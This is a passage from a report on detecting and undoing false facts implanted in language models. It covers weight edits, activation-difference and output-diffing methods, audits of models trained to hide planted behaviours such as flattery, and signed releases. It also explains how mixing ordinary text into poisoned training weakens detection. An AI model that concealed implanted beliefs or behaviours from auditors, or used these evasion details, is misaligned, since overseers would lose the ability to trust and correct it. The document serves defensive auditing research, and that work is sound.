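
For PoisonGPT, EditScope might therefore produce "Yuri Gagarin", but the inspector would still have to find the subject of the edited fact. Asking the model about Gagarin might not help, because edits seldom carry over to reversed questions. The inspector could instead ask the model very many questions and search the answers for his name, which is far easier than checking whether every answer is true.

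However, EditScope needs more than the suspect matrix. It was trained on copies of the original matrix, each with one edit added, but an inspector who has the original can find the edit by subtracting the original from the suspect matrix. Without the original, the inspector would have to make the training edits on the suspect matrix, which already contains the unknown edit, and the reported accuracies do not cover that case. EditScope would also give an answer for an unedited matrix, so the inspector first needs a reason to suspect an edit.

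### Finding the altered matrix and undoing the edit

Youssef and colleagues offer two ways to spot an altered matrix. In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, a ROME edit pushes more than 80% of the matrix's rows in the same direction, so the rows become much more alike than those in other layers. This does not work for Llama 3, where about half of the rows move one way and half move the other way.

The second test removes up to 15 of a matrix's largest rank-one pieces and counts how many different continuations the model writes for the same text as the pieces are removed. Across 100 ordinary passages, GPT-J averaged 1.37 different continuations with the unedited matrix and 2.46 with the edited one. Llama 3 averaged 1.36 and 1.84. The test needs neither the original weights nor a suspected fact, but the gap is small in Llama 3, the newer model, and an inspector would have to know the normal count for the model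 being tested.

Removing the largest pieces also undoes many edits. The model returned to its original next word for 94.5% of ROME edits in GPT-2 XL, about 80% in GPT-J and Llama 3, and 62.9% in Qwen2.5. With 15 pieces removed, Llama 3 did about as well as the edited model on six tests, including MMLU. An inspector without a reference model could use the stripped copy as a rough substitute and look for questions that the two copies answer differently, but the questions would have to include one about the altered fact. AlphaEdit edits are again harder to undo. The best result for Llama 3 required removing 2,162 pieces and recovered only 64% of the original answers.

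Zeroing the shared set of weights that Holmov and colleagues identified also undoes most ROME and MEMIT edits without anyone naming the edited facts, but finding those weights took 3,000 example edits and the original model's output. Both approaches remove useful corrections along with falsehoods. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that can reverse chosen edits and keep the rest, but only after someone has identified the facts to reverse.

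### Activation differences after training on false documents

Fine-tuning on false documents changes too many weights for these tracing methods to work. But when every document concerns the same topic, fine-tuning often biases the model towards that topic, even on unrelated text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) uses this bias in a method called the Activation Difference Lens.

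The software runs the original and the fine-tuned model on 10,000 random samples of web text. At the middle layer, it subtracts the original's activations from the fine-tuned model's for each of the first five tokens, then averages the differences over all the samples. Differences specific to individual texts largely cancel out, leaving the constant change that training added. The inspector can translate this average into words, or add a magnified version of it to the model's activations while the model answers ordinary prompts. For a model trained on false cake-baking advice, the translation produced the word "Culinary". With the magnified average added, the model responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with text about a cake-baking method.

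Minder and colleagues tested the method on 33 fine-tuned models, 20 of which had learned false facts from synthetic documents. They gave the words and the altered answers to a GPT-5 agent, which could also put five prompts to both models but received no hint about the subject of the training. A second model graded the agent's conclusions from 1 to 5. For false facts, naming the topic earned a 2, and higher grades required specific false details.

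| What the agent had | Models with a grade of 2 or more | Models with a grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences and 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences, no prompts | 82% | 24% |
| 50 prompts, no activation differences | 39% | 1% |

These percentages cover all 33 models, including some trained on risky financial advice and some trained to play a word-guessing game. The agent was much better at finding the topic than the claim. In one published example, it correctly concluded that the training concerned technical culinary instruction but did not mention the false claim, an oven temperature of 450°F. An inspector who followed up with questions about baking would probably find the claim quickly.

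The reference model does not have to be the exact parent. In a test with five false facts and two models, the agent did about as well when the reference was the version from before the developer's chat training. A method that always found a difference would be useless, but *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), which trains a network to find features that differ between two models, reports that its method did not invent differences when there were none.

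### Mixing in ordinary text

Minder and colleagues regard the trace as a form of overfitting, in which a model learns an accidental pattern in its training text. When they replaced the fine-tuned models' activations along the direction of the trace with those of the original models, the fine-tuned models predicted the false documents less well. Two of the three models also predicted ordinary text better.

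If this explanation is right, mixing ordinary text into the training data should help hide the trace. Minder and colleagues kept the number of false documents at 40,000 and added increasing amounts of ordinary web text. Adding 4,000 ordinary texts weakened the trace substantially. With 40,000, no agent averaged a grade above 2, and with 80,000, the altered answers were barely more similar to the false documents than normal answers were. As the trace weakened, the smallest Llama model also lost much of its belief in the false facts, but the other two models lost considerably less.

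Slocum and colleagues' main recipe already mixes in as many ordinary web pages as false documents, so anyone who follows it to implant a falsehood would also remove most of what the Activation Difference Lens detects, at least in models like the small ones in this experiment. Broad fine-tuning, such as the kind used to make chatbots, left little or no trace, while training for a particular field left a weaker but partly readable one. If a medical model's training texts included one false claim, the lens would therefore probably show only that the model had been trained on medical texts.

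A rank-one edit should be even harder to find this way, because it is designed to have little effect on text that does not mention the edited subject.

### Counting the words that training favours

*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares outputs instead of activations, and works better than comparing activations when ordinary text dilutes the false documents. It runs the original and the fine-tuned model on the same general text. At each position, it subtracts the original model's score for every possible next token from the fine-tuned model's score. It keeps the 100 tokens that rose most and counts how often each token appears in these lists. With 1,000 texts and 30 positions in each, a token can appear up to 30,000 times. The score of a word such as "cake" may rise slightly in thousands of places, even if "cake" may never become the most likely next word in a news article.

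The method found more relevant words than the Activation Difference Lens at every mixture tested, up to two ordinary texts per false document. It needs a reference model and scores for all tokens.

Kocher and colleagues also tried the method on a version of Llama 3.3 70B that had learned 52 false beliefs about reward models, programs that score a language model's answers during training. Further training had taught it to hide these beliefs. In one pass, without a question about any of them, the method surfaced words related to at least a third. "Chocolate", for example, matched the false belief that reward models prefer recipes containing chocolate, even when it is inappropriate. But the word alone does not reveal the claim, and Kocher and colleagues could check the words against the full list of beliefs. The results also depended on the text used. Spanish and multilingual text brought up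 colour words linked to a belief about Spanish answers.

They also separated the favoured words into groups that tend to rise together. For a model trained on false claims about both cakes and code comments, one group concerned baking and another coding. A third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters, which came from the headings in the synthetic documents. An inspector would learn something about the training text from such a group even if its subject remained unclear.

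An inspector who can see only the answers can have a language model read both models' replies to many prompts and describe the differences. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) found that this works about as well as a method based on sparse autoencoders. The language model can describe only differences that appear in the replies, so it would miss a single false fact unless a prompt touched on it.

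### Audits without a reference model

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tests how well an automated inspector can find hidden behaviours without the original model to compare against. It uses 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests, and not to admit to it. None of the 14 is a false claim about the world, so the benchmark is indirect evidence about implanted facts.

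The auditor, an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, was told that each model had a planted behaviour but not what it was. It had ten guesses and succeeded if any was correct. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best extra tool raised this to 58.0%. In that tool, a second language model writes many text openings, which the suspect model continues outside the chat format.

It worked particularly well on models trained on synthetic documents, where the auditor succeeded in 86.6% or 82.6% of runs, depending on how the researchers had trained the models not to confess. Because these models had learned from documents, asking them to continue one probably brought out similar text. An inspector without a reference model could try the same method to look for an implanted claim, though the marker that Slocum and colleagues put before each synthetic document might weaken the effect.

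Tools that read activations helped less, and on the most resistant models they lowered the success rate. The average success rate was 22.2% on the hardest group, which had learned its behaviours from example conversations and had the stronger training against confession. The auditor, Haiku 4.5, is a small model from 2025, and it never used a simpler text-continuation tool in two-thirds of the runs that offered one. A stronger auditor might use the tools better, but finding a false fact is harder than finding a behaviour, because the fact could concern any subject and most conversations would never reach it.

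Researchers have also tried to make a model report its own changes. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) notes that fine-tuned models can sometimes describe what they have learned, but not reliably. To improve this, researchers fine-tune many copies of one model in known ways, then train an adapter, a small set of extra weights, so that each copy correctly describes its own change. They then add the adapter to a new fine-tuned copy and ask how its behaviour has changed, as described in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026). This method does not require a suspected fact, but the adapter must fit the right base model and be trained on changes similar enough to the unknown one. *WaXup* (2026) found that such an adapter can quickly memorise its training examples, within 300 steps in one case, and proposes training on averages of the fine-tuned models'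 weights to prevent this.

### What a signed release proves

A signed release lets a buyer detect tampering without a second copy of the model to compare against. The publisher calculates the file's hash and signs it with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Changing even one weight invalidates the signature, and an attacker without the secret key cannot make a new one. This is safer than posting a hash beside the file, because an attacker who can replace the file may be able to replace the hash too.

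The buyer still has to know whose signature to expect. Whoever ran the "EleuterAI" account could have signed the edited GPT-J with their own key, and the signature would have been valid. A valid signature confirms only that the key's owner released the file, not that the model's outputs are true or that the owner's training data was free of falsehoods. If a falsehood came from that data, no comparison with the original will reveal it.

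Mithril Security proposed a kind of certificate that ties a model's weights to particular data and code. Such a certificate would be more useful if the publisher also released the data. Under Slocum and colleagues' recipe, half of the training documents concern the false claim, so a random sample of ten would include at least one of them 99.9% of the time. If the planted text made up 0.1% of the documents, as in Zhang and colleagues' poisoned training data, a sample of ten would include one only about 1% of the time, and the reader would still have to recognise it as false.
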